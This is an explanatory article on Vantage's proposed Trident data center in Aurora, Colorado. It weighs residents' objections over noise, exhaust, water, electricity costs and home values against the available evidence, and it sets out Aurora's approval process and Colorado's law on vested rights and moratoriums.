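# Vantage's Trident data center in Aurora, Colorado, and its offer to relocate

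## The Trident campus and the city it was proposed for

Vantage Data Centers, a Denver-based developer, proposed the Trident data center campus for the Windler development in northeast Aurora, Colorado, a large city on Denver's eastern side. Its two buildings would have stood beside some of Aurora's newer neighborhoods. Residents fought the plan through the fall of 2026. In October, Vantage asked the city to hold off on new data center rules while it looked for another site. Mayor Mike Coffman refused to support "any delays", as Harford reported in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium* (2026), one of a series of articles for the local newspaper Sentinel Colorado. On November 23, the city council passed a moratorium, a temporary legal stop on accepting or approving applications for a kind of building. It runs through September 2027, according to Harford's *Aurora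 City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027* (2026). Vantage gave up the site at about the same time, a decision Harford attributed to community concerns about the nearby neighborhoods in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (2026).

### What a company like Vantage builds

A data center is a building that houses many computer servers, along with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running day and night. Banks, social networks, cloud storage services and AI companies all depend on data centers, so not every data center is used for AI. Many people outside the industry have never had reason to think about where their files are stored. Amy Wiles, an Aurora council member who was researching new rules, toured a data center in June 2026 and then told a meeting of roughly 80 residents and officials what she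 had learned about the cloud. "It's a data center, and shame on me for not knowing that," she said, according to Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* (2026).

Vantage is a wholesale developer. It finds land and power, puts up the building, and leases very large blocks of space to customers who fill it with their own computers. A colocation company rents smaller spaces to many tenants under one roof. CoreSite, a colocation company building in Denver, told Denver7, a local television station, that its own buildings house many tenants, while a "hyperscale" center typically houses a single company and exists specifically for AI. CoreSite is a competitor with an interest in avoiding the hostility toward AI, but its description fits Vantage's market. Vantage's website lists its customers as top cloud providers, hyperscalers (the few companies that run computing on the largest scale) and leading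 technology companies.

Those customers buy a standard product. Data Center Frontier's *DCF Tours* describes a tour of a Vantage building in Virginia, where a guide said that facades vary from place to place but "the guts of the building are the same", whether in Arizona or Germany. Vantage's other campuses therefore give some idea of what it would have built in Aurora, at least where the Aurora plans lack detail.

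DigitalBridge, an investment firm that specializes in digital infrastructure, bought Vantage from the private equity firm Silver Lake in January 2017, according to Baxtel's *Vantage*, a set of pages in an online directory of data centers. Vantage now refers to "a consortium of investors". An undated company profile in PeerSpot's *IBM Data Center Outsourcing alternatives and competitors* lists two of them, DigitalBridge and PSP Investments, a Canadian pension manager. The profile is weak evidence of who owned how much of Vantage in 2026. In September 2026, Vantage secured a $2 billion credit facility for early-stage projects in North America, so it was not obviously short of money. The facility initially covered three developments, which Baxtel does not identify.

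Baxtel lists no tenant and no AI purpose for Trident. A wholesale developer can start work long before it announces a customer, and may never announce one. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation for a three-story Vantage data center lists the tenant as "Not Assigned". AI is still a reasonable guess for Trident based on Vantage's usual business, though it is not an established fact about this project. Vantage's big Wisconsin project is an AI campus, and in October 2026 the company reserved more than a gigawatt's worth of new power equipment for its hyperscale sites.

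### The plan for the site

Vantage submitted a site plan, a detailed drawing of the buildings, equipment and access, for Aurora's approval. The city was still reviewing it in October 2026 as case DA-1707-46, "Trident Data Center at Windler". Baxtel describes the plan as two two-story buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet on a 108-acre lot at 23001 East 48th Avenue. It lists 2028 as the planned year and Xcel Energy, the region's main electric utility, as the power supplier.

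Other descriptions of Trident put it at nearly 900,000 square feet, which looks like the same number rounded up. Some accounts place the campus at a different location, East 38th Avenue, south of 48th, and E-470, the toll road around the eastern edge of the Denver area. The street address in the city case is a better guide to where the buildings would have gone, and the intersection was probably a rough landmark. Vantage's other holdings may have added to the confusion. Baxtel separately lists, as land for possible expansion, another 35 acres that the company held at East 48th Avenue and E-470, about half a mile from the first Trident building.

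Trident's two buildings would have averaged around 430,000 square feet each, which is large but ordinary for Vantage. A single building at the company's campus near Abilene, Texas, has 453,385 square feet and an estimated cost of $1.3 billion, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026). At the same cost per square foot, Trident would have cost about $2.5 billion. Land and labor costs differ in Colorado, so this figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

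Baxtel omits the details about Trident that matter most to a neighbor, including its power capacity, its substation (the equipment that steps high-voltage power down for use on the site), its cooling design, the number of backup generators and the distance to the nearest home. Press coverage did not always fill these gaps. The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026), which reported the company's withdrawal on November 24, still said that the exact location and scale "were not immediately available".

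Trident's power capacity can be estimated from Vantage's planned campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, which would have four buildings with roughly 2.5 million square feet and at least one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of electricity (The Daily Reporter, 2025). Scaling down by floor area gives about 340 megawatts for Trident. Aurora's largest data center, owned by QTS, has a capacity of 160 megawatts. The estimate may well be too high, because the four Wisconsin buildings are only a first phase and the gigawatt could include later ones. Trident would also need less power if its tenant used less power-intensive computers. Still, the estimate would have to be more than three times too high for Trident to fall below 100 megawatts, the threshold for a hyperscale data center in the Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*.

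A campus like this would also have backup generators, which run on diesel at many data centers. BizTimes, a Wisconsin business publication, found generators, transformers and dry coolers among the equipment in the Port Washington plans. How many generators Trident would have needed depends on its power capacity, and that figure is missing.

### Two ways to cool a data center

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the cooling system must carry out of the building. Evaporative cooling removes the heat by evaporating water, often in an outdoor cooling tower, much as sweat cools skin. The operator must constantly replace the water that evaporates. To Oracle (2026), a cloud company that builds its own data centers, the main question for a community worried about water is whether the system evaporates water day after day or recirculates the same liquid.

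Closed-loop cooling is the second kind. A liquid picks up heat near the servers, releases it through outdoor equipment such as a dry cooler (in effect a large radiator with fans), and returns to the servers. The system needs little new water after the first fill, but it uses more electricity. Michael Grassmick, a vice president at QTS, told an Aurora town hall in June that the less water a data center needs, the more energy it uses, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora considers targeted regulations for new data centers amidst growing concerns*.

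Trident would probably have used a closed loop. Vantage's blog post *Cooling Without the Drain* describes closed-loop cooling as one of the technologies the company is deploying, and the dry coolers in Wisconsin also suggest it would have used one here. Marshall Brown, who runs Aurora's water utility, said in the summer that the city's standards effectively prohibit facilities that rely heavily on evaporation, Axios reported. None of this is a commitment by Vantage about this site.

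### The neighborhoods around it

The Trident site was in the Windler development. In *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*, Harford (2026) also connected the dispute with The Reserve and Green Valley Ranch, a big residential area that crosses the Denver–Aurora line. Opposition was already loud when the article appeared at the end of September. One objector, apparently a retiree, reminded council members that they too would "one day settle into retirement". Opponents later formed a nonprofit called Join Unite, whose members appear in The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026).

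How close Trident's buildings would have come to houses depended on the site's layout as well as its size. In planning law, a setback is the minimum distance between a building or its equipment and a property line or homes. If both floors of each building were the same size, the two buildings together would have covered a bit less than a tenth of the 108 acres. The remaining land had space for a wide buffer, but also for generators, cooling equipment, roads and perhaps more buildings. A neighbor's experience would have depended on which of these ended up on the residential side.

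The trouble with Vantage's proposal was the particular piece of land. Data centers were not new to this part of the metropolitan area. Baxtel lists a 150,000-square-foot one from 2001 less than three miles from the first Trident building, and QTS's campus under four miles away.

### Aurora's government and its data centers

Ten council members and a mayor govern Aurora. During the dispute, the members were Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Alison Coombs, Curtis Gardner, Stephanie Hancock, Gianina Horton, Alli Jackson, Angela Lawson, Ruben Medina and Amy Wiles. Nine of them appear in Sentinel Colorado's account of an August vote on data center rules, and Horton appears in Harford's *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'* (2026). Wiles represents a fast-growing district in eastern Aurora that she says is ripe for data centers.

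As mayor, Coffman can break a tie. In August the council divided evenly over a resolution from Wiles that included a pause on new applications, and Coffman's vote defeated it. The mayor also seems able to vote when there is no tie. A narrower resolution passed by 7 to 4 the same night, and because the council has ten members, the eleventh vote must have been Coffman's.

The city manager, Jason Batchelor, runs Aurora's day-to-day administration. Batchelor does not vote on policy, but the council can direct the manager to draft it, and in August it gave Batchelor 35 days to recommend changes to the data center rules. City officials had discussed data centers well before Trident came to them. In February 2023 a council committee held an information-only discussion of data center infrastructure with a speaker from the Aurora Economic Development Council, according to the City of Aurora's *Planning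 and Economic Development meeting packet* (2023). The packet gave the council's goal as being "a great place to locate, expand and operate a business".

Batchelor said at the June 2026 town hall that Aurora had nine established data centers, the oldest from the 1990s, and five more at various stages of the city's development process. Sentinel Colorado did not name the five, so it is unclear whether Trident was one of them. The Federation of American Scientists counted 68 operating data centers statewide in June and another 17 in the pipeline. If the two counts use similar definitions, which is far from certain, Aurora had about an eighth of Colorado's existing data centers and nearly a third of those in the pipeline.

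The federation also wrote that Colorado had no hyperscale data center in operation, which seems to conflict with QTS's 160 megawatts in Aurora. That figure is probably the QTS site's full capacity rather than its current draw, since Baxtel expects the campus to take ten years to reach capacity. If so, Trident could have become one of the first hyperscale data centers in the state.

Developers had reason to consider Aurora because it had available land and power, according to the real estate firm CBRE, cited by Axios. They also had fewer alternatives than a year earlier, since Denver had imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers and Jefferson County, west of Denver, had imposed a ten-month pause. The Federation of American Scientists counted moratoriums of some kind in half of Colorado's twelve most populous counties, but not in Arapahoe or Adams, where most of Aurora lies.

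## What residents objected to and what the evidence says

### The September 28 meeting

Angry residents objected to Trident at the Aurora City Council on September 28, 2026. One objector reminded council members that they too would retire one day and hoped they would not be "betrayed by developers and government officials", Harford reported that night. It is unclear from the remark what builders or sales agents had told people who bought homes nearby.

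Tara Miller, a member of the residents' group Join Unite, told The Denver Focal in November that its members were excited to hear that Vantage would move and that a moratorium was coming. Dan Bergander, another member, said "it took the stress off us". Miller also wanted the state to step in because, she said, regulating data centers "city by city, plot of land by plot of land" was not working.

Some objections in Aurora had little to do with any one site. Axios reported that at the June listening session, Paige Dayton, 20, said people that age were out of work or wondering how to enter industries that AI was taking over, and that AI could not expand without new data centers. A study of the Windler land could not resolve that concern, but researchers can, at least in principle, measure a data center's noise and exhaust and its effects on water, electricity bills and home values.

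### Noise

Most of a data center's everyday noise comes from its cooling equipment, which runs day and night. Fans push air through the building and across outdoor coolers, and large refrigeration machines called chillers add the hum of their compressors. Backup generators are louder but run only occasionally.

Engineers measure sound in decibels, a logarithmic scale. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Sound from a single small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a chiller that measures 60 decibels at 100 meters would measure 54 at 200 meters and 48 at 400. Moving this chiller from 100 to 400 meters away from a house would make it sound less than half as loud there.

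A campus the size of Trident would not have followed this rule exactly, because it would have had many machines and their sound adds up. Ten identical chillers are 10 decibels louder than one, so a neighbor would have to live about three times as far away to hear the same level. The machines would also have been spread out, since Baxtel puts the two buildings about 340 meters apart. Near a long row of equipment, moving away from the closest machine hardly changes the distance to the machines at the ends, so the sound fades more slowly. If a row 400 meters long measures 60 decibels at 100 meters from its middle, it will still measure about 50 at 400 meters, instead of the 48 expected under the rule. Wind or a layer of warm air can also bend sound back toward the ground. Low notes pass through walls more easily than high ones.

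Distance still reduces noise a lot. Linn Valley, Kansas, drafted an ordinance that would keep data centers at least 500 feet from any home, and large ones at least 1,000 feet. Moving from 500 to 1,000 feet away lowers the noise from a single machine by about 6 decibels, and from a campus by somewhat less. In the summer, Aurora's city manager, Batchelor, responded in general terms to worries about location, saying that the city already limited where data centers could go. Those limits had not kept Trident's site plan away from the edge of a residential area.

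Colorado's statewide noise limits use the dB(A) scale, which discounts low frequencies because people hear them less well. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that this scale under-reports the low-frequency noise of data centers by more than 10 decibels. A pure 100-hertz hum that measures 65 on the dB(C) scale, which keeps most of the low frequencies, measures only about 46 on the dB(A) scale. Weld County, north of Aurora, has added a limit of 65 dB(C) at the property line, though the federation considers it unclear whether that is the right number. If Aurora relied on dB(A) alone, a data center could meet the city's limit and still hum loudly enough to bother people indoors.

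Good noise measurements near homes are scarce. *Data Center Impacts on Public Health and Environment* (Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), a memo by the Colorado legislature's nonpartisan staff, cites a 2025 study of Virginia's "Data Center Alley". Afternoon noise there averaged 28.0 decibels in neighborhoods 200 feet from data centers and 22.3 decibels two miles away. Both numbers are oddly low for a suburban afternoon, when 45 or 50 would be ordinary, so the 5.7-decibel difference is probably more reliable than either level. Sound at these levels does not damage hearing, but the Virginia researchers thought the low hum might affect well-being. Other research cited in the memo links long exposure to sound below 200 hertz with poorer health and reasoning.

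Neighbors' own accounts are worse than the Virginia averages. In *‘I literally just leave my house’*, Moilanen (2026) described for The Salt Lake Tribune a constant hum and generator noise beside homes in West Jordan, Utah. One resident, Susan Jurges, said the first loss was the view of the mountains. In Aurora, Illinois (not Colorado), dozens of families live with a hum from a CyrusOne data center. One speaker told that city's council, "You cannot only hear it, but you can feel it," according to CBS News' *Aurora City Council to possibly place strict regulations on new data centers*. These cases show that the problem is real but not how common it is, because reporters go where people are complaining.

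Vantage knew about such complaints elsewhere. In April 2026 it was planning a town hall in the Sterling district of Loudoun County, Virginia. Development Docket (2026), a local news site, mentioned the town hall in its advice to residents affected by data center noise or poor air quality.

### Diesel exhaust

Diesel generators keep the computers running when the grid fails. Their exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, and exposure to these pollutants raises rates of respiratory and heart disease. A neighbor's exposure depends on how many generators there are, how long they run and which way the wind blows.

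Trident's generator count is unknown, but a Denver project allows a rough estimate. Capital & Main's *As States Spend Millions to Woo Data Centers* describes 14 diesel generators, each the size of a shipping container, along a new building in the Elyria-Swansea neighborhood. The building appears to be one of three on a CoreSite campus that the Federation of American Scientists puts at 60 megawatts. If it accounts for a third of that power, it has 0.7 generators per megawatt. At that ratio, Trident would have needed about 70 generators at 100 megawatts. It would have needed well over 200 at 340 megawatts, the size that Vantage's Wisconsin plans suggest, though Vantage could have used fewer, larger generators.

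Each generator would have run rarely. Residents worried about monthly generator tests at a data center proposed for Colorado Springs, according to Axios' *Revolt over data center points to rising resistance in Colorado Springs* (2026). But on a monthly schedule, testing 70 generators one at a time would mean more than two tests a day. Testing them in groups would leave more quiet days but produce more noise and smoke at once.

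Colorado's health department already requires permits for generators. Federal rules allow generators to run for reasons other than outages and tests. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency determined that data centers could run theirs for up to 50 hours a year (0.6% of the year) in non-emergency conditions, under a financial arrangement with another party. If that party is a utility short of power, the hours will probably fall on hot afternoons, when the Denver area's ozone pollution tends to be worst.

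The strongest evidence on health is national. In their memo, Vilonen and colleagues cite a model in which pollution from US data centers could cause about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms and 1,300 premature deaths. The model covers pollution from the whole life cycle of computing, including the power plants that supply the electricity, so dividing its totals by the number of data centers would not give the risk to people living near one. They call for more research into long-term health in communities around data centers.

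Local monitoring would fill part of the gap. The Federation of American Scientists wants continuous air and temperature monitors at every data center of 10 megawatts or more within three miles of homes, schools or farms. Trident would easily have qualified. The proposal includes temperature monitors because data centers release waste heat outdoors day and night. Operators can also cut exhaust by using batteries or fuel cells instead of diesel generators.

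Residents can also negotiate over some of this. At a public meeting in Elyria-Swansea, people questioned Xcel, Denver Water and state health officials about water use, noise and air quality. The Denver Gazette (2026) reported that CoreSite said it remained committed to the city's mediation process for a "Good Neighbor Agreement". Such an agreement could, for example, limit generator tests to weekday afternoons.

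### Water in a drought year

Vantage's proposal came while Aurora was restricting water use, so residents had reason to question a project they associated with heavy use. On April 7, 2026, the city declared a Stage 1 drought and set a target of cutting water use by 20%. The declaration limited outdoor watering, added surcharges and restricted some new turf. On October 1, three days after the council heard from Trident's opponents, the city announced more watering rules.

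The city answered that data centers use very little water. Marshall Brown, the head of Aurora Water, said the nine existing ones together accounted for 0.3% of the city's supply. That figure is weaker evidence about Trident than about the existing centers, because Trident would have been very large and its water use would have depended almost entirely on its cooling system.

Trident's possible water use spans a wide range. The Federation of American Scientists uses an average of 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, a 340-megawatt Trident running at full capacity all year would have used about 1.4 billion gallons, as much as 22,000 Colorado households use. For its 60-megawatt campus in Denver, CoreSite projected a maximum of 805,000 gallons a day, which works out to slightly more than the federation's average rate. Air-cooled chillers, by contrast, use no water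 for cooling, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that Vilonen and colleagues cite.

Trident's water use would probably have been near the low end, since it would likely have used a closed loop. Denver7's *Aurora city council takes first steps toward data center regulations* reported that the council was moving toward an explicit ban on evaporative systems. If the city had held Vantage to a closed loop, water would have been the weakest of the main objections to the project.

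Saving water has drawbacks besides the extra electricity, however. Systems that release heat into dry air need big outdoor fans, which may mean more noise for neighbors. Some of the water use also moves to power plants. US data centers used about 66 billion liters directly in 2023, while generating their electricity used nearly 800 billion. Wind and solar farms need no water once they are running, so the water used to generate Trident's electricity would have depended on where Xcel got the power.

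### Electricity bills

Arapahoe County leaders toured data centers around the time of the council meeting and heard Xcel's view of how they affect other customers' bills. Nathan Steele of Xcel denied that data centers raise household electricity rates and said that they "pay their own way" (Harford, 2026, *Arapahoe County leaders tour data centers amid community pushback, regulations*).

A utility recovers the large fixed costs of its power plants, lines and substations from all its customers. If it has capacity to spare, a big new customer helps cover those costs without adding much to them, and other customers' rates can even fall. But their rates can rise if the utility has to build more capacity to serve the new customer.

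Data centers this large usually do require new construction. The QTS campus in Aurora should become one of Xcel's biggest customers, with more than 177 megawatts of planned capacity, according to The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers*. At 340 megawatts, Trident would have been nearly twice as large. A statement by critics of data centers, reposted on longform.social, attributes to Xcel an estimate that new data centers could raise its peak demand by more than 30% by 2035. That is a weak source for an important number, but the estimate is consistent with the size of the projects.

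Suppose new plants and lines for a data center add $100 million a year to Xcel's costs for 30 years. If the data center pays all of it, Steele is right. If it closes after ten years and owes nothing more, Xcel still has to recover the remaining 20 years of costs. Spread over a million customers, that is $100 per customer per year, unless another large user takes over the capacity. These figures are invented, but the risk is familiar. Vilonen and colleagues note that developers may approach several utilities at once about the same project, which can lead utilities to overestimate how much they need to build.

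The best independent evidence against Steele's claim comes from the market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The monitor concluded that data center growth was the main reason for tight supply and high prices in PJM's capacity market, where utilities pay power plants to be available. In Colorado, however, Xcel's rates change only with the approval of the state's Public Utilities Commission, so a price spike in a regional auction cannot pass straight to households in Aurora. But the commission still has to decide who pays for new equipment.

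In August 2026, the Nevada utility NV Energy sued Tract, a Denver-based data center company, alleging that Tract had failed to cover the costs of serving its facilities and had shifted them to other customers, according to Baxtel. The case concerns another state and the allegation may be wrong, but it came from a utility, and utilities generally gain from selling more power.

HB26-1030, a Colorado bill that failed in the 2026 legislative session, would have required data center developers to invest in modernizing the grid to receive tax incentives. In a statement published by Earthjustice, Jamie Valdez of the advocacy group GreenLatinos warned that residents could end up subsidizing the industry "without proper protections." The risk depends largely on those protections. Steele's promise would be fairly safe if the contract included a long minimum term, a minimum monthly payment and an exit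 fee. Without such terms, the promise is a prediction about what a customer will do for decades and how the commission will divide the costs. The evidence doesn't support it as an unqualified claim about all data centers.

### Home values and disclosure

Many of Trident's neighbors had bought homes recently, so a fall in prices could have cost them much of their savings. There is too little evidence on whether data centers lower home prices to estimate an effect for Aurora. Oklahoma's SB 1488 directs a state agency to investigate effects on property within three miles of data centers, along with water and utility rates, which suggests that legislators there considered the question unsettled.

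A data center's effect on home prices is hard to measure. Developers look for cheap land near highways and power lines, where houses may already sell for less, so lower prices near a data center may be due to the highway or power lines. In fast-growing areas, rising demand for land can hide the loss in value on the few streets where residents hear the fans. Prices may also move when a project is announced, years before it makes any noise. A convincing study would follow sales of similar homes before and after the announcement, at several distances, and would count the homes that failed to sell.

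A buyer can feel betrayed by a view of a data center even if the house keeps its value. A couple in Fairfax County, Virginia, had a similar experience when, shortly after they moved in, the investment firm Starwood Capital began considering a nearby commercial property for a data center called Plaza 500, according to Fortune (2024). Neighbors protested and attended county meetings. The county tightened its zoning rules in September 2024 but exempted Plaza 500.

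A seller cannot disclose a project before anyone has proposed it, but could tell buyers about neighboring land known to allow data centers or to have been bought for one. The accusation at the September meeting does not establish that anyone misled buyers around Windler. That would depend on the zoning, the sales documents and when the builders learned of Vantage's plans.

### Revenue and jobs

Aurora had good reasons to want the money. The city scheduled four mandatory furlough days for its employees in 2026, and in November it asked voters to raise sales and use taxes by 0.325% to back about $265 million in bonds for roads and public buildings.

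Data centers can greatly increase a local government's tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, projects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them in fiscal 2027, according to Development Docket. The county ended fiscal 2025 with a $194 million surplus, largely because of data centers. A state delegate proposed spending surplus money on studying and reducing their effects on residents.

Loudoun has far more data centers than Aurora, so it is a poor guide to how much tax revenue two buildings would generate. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 17 proposed projects in Colorado could generate $144 million in tax revenue over ten years. That averages less than $1 million per project per year, although a campus of Trident's size would presumably generate more. Computers make up most of a data center's value, and tenants replace them every few years, so a city's income depends heavily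 on whether it taxes that equipment and what rebates it grants. A revenue promise for Trident would be hard to judge without those terms.

Most of the jobs are in construction. The federation estimates that the same 17 projects would create 28,696 construction jobs, a substantial gain for building workers and their unions. It estimates that a 100-megawatt data center has only 43 permanent jobs, most of them low-paid work such as security and cleaning, and does not know how quickly that number rises with size. If it rose in proportion, a 340-megawatt Trident would have employed about 146 people on a 108-acre site. A warehouse or factory on the same land might well employ more people but also bring more trucks.

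### The evidence about this site

On October 15, Sentinel Colorado's editorial board pointed out in *Only facts and details can solve Aurora's data center dilemma* (2026) that national averages and other cities' troubles were of limited use in the debate. The board called for "vetted, site-specific evidence" that would let the city tell real hazards from speculation.

The one document known to exist for Trident is the site plan the city was reviewing. Baxtel's listing mentions no noise, air, water or electricity study. Developers often submit such studies during a review, so the case file may contain some, but none had given residents and Vantage a shared set of facts to argue from.

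The most useful evidence would have been a noise model that covered every fan, chiller and generator on the plan and predicted day and night levels at the nearest homes in both dB(A) and dB(C). An air model could have estimated exhaust at the same homes from the number of generators and their test schedule. A binding limit on annual water use would have been more useful than a forecast. The council also needed to see at least the minimum payments and exit fee in Xcel's electricity contract.

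Vetting sound studies matters as much as having them. Opponents of the Colorado Springs project had sound studies to read but "remain unconvinced by the data", according to the website of the group Integrity Matters, quoted in the Colorado Times Recorder (2026). The group said officials approved the project without data it had asked for. It also wanted permanent sound monitors, noise standards for the generators and chillers written into covenants on the land, and seats for neighbors on the committee overseeing them. Terms like these would let residents check a developer's forecast after the machines were running instead of taking it on trust.

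## How Aurora approves a data center and what limits its power to refuse

Colorado cities decide most building projects by applying rules they have already written. So even with a careful noise study, Aurora could not have rejected Trident unless its rules made noise a reason for rejection. Its options depended on how it had zoned the land and when Vantage filed its site plan.

### Where data centers can go

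Aurora's zoning code has a table showing which land uses are allowed in each zone district. A use listed as "permitted" in a district is allowed there by right. The project must still meet the city's standards, but the city can't refuse the use itself because neighbors dislike it. A conditional use needs separate approval after a public hearing, which gives the city more room to decide whether the use suits the location.

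Sentinel Colorado reported after the June town hall that developers can build data centers by right in industrial zones, airport districts and mixed-use office-industrial areas. Some other mixed-use zones require conditional use approval, and the remaining zones, including residential ones, do not allow data centers. The table in the City of Aurora's *Use Regulations* is consistent with that summary, listing five districts where data centers are permitted and two where they are conditional.

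These rules were fairly new. On November 9, 2022, the Planning and Zoning Commission, made up of unpaid residents appointed by the council, voted 6–0 to recommend changing the code on data centers, according to the City of Aurora's *Summary of Planning and Zoning Commission Votes* (2022). The council was scheduled to consider the change on November 28. The latest amendment listed under the table of uses is dated three weeks later, so the current rules for data centers probably come from this change.

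Some large developments are in planned development zones, where the permitted uses come from the master plan that the city approved along with the zoning. If Windler's land had this zoning, the master plan would have settled whether a data center could go there. The commission holds a hearing before it decides on a master plan, but a new development's hearing comes before most of the future neighbors have moved in.

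### From filing to decision

A developer starts by filing a site plan with the city's planning department. If the project needs other approvals, such as a conditional use, the developer has to request them in the same application. The building permit is separate.

The city then notifies the owners of adjoining property and any registered neighborhood group whose boundaries lie within a mile of the site, according to the City of Aurora's *Zoning and Subdivision Procedures*. The notice contains a project description and a conceptual sketch. A family three streets away with no registered group would not receive the notice.

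For some types of application, the city requires a neighborhood meeting if a registered group asks for one, if the city receives significant comments, or if the planning director expects controversy. The meeting takes place at least 14 days after the notice goes out. The developer must present the proposed uses and the size, height and location of the buildings, but doesn't have to bring detailed engineering, so neighbors might not learn how loud a data center would be. People who attend can submit their own summary of the meeting, which the city must include in its review.

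The planning director, a city employee, can decide on the site plan without a public hearing or refer the decision to the commission. A developer who wants a major exception to the code's standards, which Aurora calls a major adjustment, must also go before the commission at a hearing.

Aurora used to hold more hearings on site plans in some parts of the city. Under the code in effect in April 2024, the commission held hearings on major site plans in Subareas A and B. In Subarea C, staff approved them if the developer had not asked for major adjustments, according to the City of Aurora. Windler's location on the city's growing eastern edge suggests that it was in Subarea C. If so, its neighbors would have had no automatic hearing under the old code either.

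Conditional uses follow a different route. The director reviews the application, and the commission holds a hearing and decides.

Either way, the council can make the city's final decision. It hears appeals and can "call up" a decision for its own review. In both cases the council acts more like a court than a legislature, because its members have to apply the criteria in the code to the evidence before them, even if they would prefer a different code. Whoever loses has 28 days under Colorado's court rules to ask a state district court to review the decision. The judge considers whether the city followed its own law and had evidence for its decision, and can still uphold a decision that the judge thinks was a poor choice.

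An appeal can achieve little when the zoning already allows the use, as happened in Colorado Springs. The city's planning department found that a data center called Project Taurus was a permitted use in a former Intel chip plant, and staff approved it. The planning commission rejected opponents' appeal, according to the Pikes Peak Bulletin's *CO Springs Planning Commissioners reject activists' attempt to stop data center*. Project Taurus was going into an existing industrial building that had already housed a Bitcoin mine, so it was probably easier to justify than Trident.

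### Trident's place in the process

Trident's site plan was still under review in October 2026, so there was no decision for anyone to appeal or for the council to call up.

It is less clear whether the zoning allowed Trident by right. Baxtel, a trade directory, describes the case only as a site plan. Vantage would have had to include any conditional use request in the same application, so it may not have needed one. Harford reported that in October Mayor Coffman called for rules that would ensure "we never have another Trident situation again", which would be an odd demand if the existing rules already let the council refuse the project. Neither clue is conclusive, because Baxtel may have left out part of the case name and Coffman may have wanted stricter rules for other reasons.

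If Trident needed conditional use approval, the commission could have considered whether a data center belonged beside these homes at all, and the council could have reviewed its decision. If Vantage could build by right, the city could rule only on details such as height, landscaping, access, water and noise. The noise rules offered limited help because the code held data centers to the same limits as other businesses, and Batchelor, the city manager, said the city would evaluate noise levels if someone complained, by which time the fans would be running.

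The code lets the planning director decide which data and studies a complete application must include. The city could have used this power to require a noise model or a count of generators. But a developer would object, with some justification, if the city added a long list of studies months into the review.

### Which rules apply to a pending application

A vested right protects a developer from rules adopted after its project reaches a certain stage. That stage varies by state. In some states, rights can vest when a developer submits a complete permit application or when the government issues a permit, according to the law firm Vorys. Other states require more than the government's approval.

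Colorado law (sections 24-68-101 to 24-68-106 of the state's statutes) protects developers at two points. The key document is a "site specific development plan", which describes with reasonable certainty the type and intensity of use on a particular piece of land.

The first protection begins when the developer submits the plan, which the local government must then judge under the laws in force that day. A city can still apply new rules to a pending application if they are necessary for the immediate preservation of public health and safety. The developer does not yet have a right to approval at this stage.

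The second protection begins when the city approves the plan after notice and a public hearing. The developer then has a vested right to build what the plan describes, normally for three years, though the city can agree to a longer period. The city can still enforce general rules such as building and fire codes, but it can't block the project with a new zoning law unless the owner consents, the city pays compensation, or a serious hazard turns up that nobody could reasonably have discovered earlier.

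Suppose two companies each plan a data center 600 feet from the nearest home, on land where the zoning allows it. Company A files on September 1, 2026. On December 1 the council adopts a 1,000-foot setback, and Company B files two weeks later. The city must reject B's plan or make B move the proposed building. It must review A's plan under the rules in force in September, which had no such setback, unless it can show that the new setback is urgently needed for health and safety.

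Now suppose the city holds a hearing and approves A's plan on March 1, 2027. A's right lasts until March 1, 2030. If the council bans data centers on the land in June 2027, the city owes A what A spent after the approval, with interest. If A spent $4 million before the approval and $10 million after it, the city owes about $10 million. Under this law, it owes nothing for the earlier $4 million or for any fall in the land's value.

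In October 2026, Vantage's plan for Trident was pending and not yet approved, so the company had no vested right to build. The council had not adopted a moratorium, and when it passed one in November, Trident's application was already on file. Sentinel Colorado reported that the standards the council ordered in its August resolution would apply to future data centers and not to those already in the development process. Microsoft, whose application arrived just before the November vote, was also able to move forward, according to Harford.

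Under the statute, local governments designate which of their approvals create vested rights, so the city could have argued that the law doesn't protect an ordinary site plan. That argument would be hard to win, because the whole purpose of a site plan is to show what a developer will build and where.

The hearing requirement is a more serious problem for developers because Aurora's planning director can approve a site plan without a public hearing, and such an approval may not create the three-year right. A developer could instead invoke older, judge-made law, which protects builders who have spent substantial sums in reliance on a permit. Vantage had no building permit for Trident because the city had not approved the site plan.

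### What courts allow in a moratorium

During a moratorium, a city doesn't have to approve projects under rules it is about to replace. Without one, developers can respond to an announcement of stricter rules by rushing to apply under the old ones. Colorado's protection for pending applications gives them more reason to rush, because a developer who files in time stays under the old rules.

The leading Colorado case on temporary moratoriums is *Droste v. Board of County Commissioners of Pitkin County* (2007). Pitkin County had stopped taking land use applications for ten months while it worked on a master plan. A landowner argued that this violated a state law limiting temporary county zoning rules to six months. The Colorado Supreme Court sided with the county. It held that a separate law, the state's land use enabling act, gives local governments broad power to plan for and regulate land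 use, and that this power covers a temporary moratorium of reasonable length.

Aurora's moratorium also lasts about ten months, which makes it easy to defend as a pause on new applications. *Droste* is less helpful to the city against a project already under review, because the county's power to pause did not override the separate law on pending applications.

A landowner can also argue that a moratorium takes property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners around Lake Tahoe challenged two moratoriums that had together stopped them from building for 32 months. They wanted the US Supreme Court to treat any temporary ban on all use of land as an automatic taking, but the court refused, 6 to 3. Judges must instead weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing,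 and the character of the government's action. But the majority suggested that courts might be more skeptical of moratoriums lasting more than a year.

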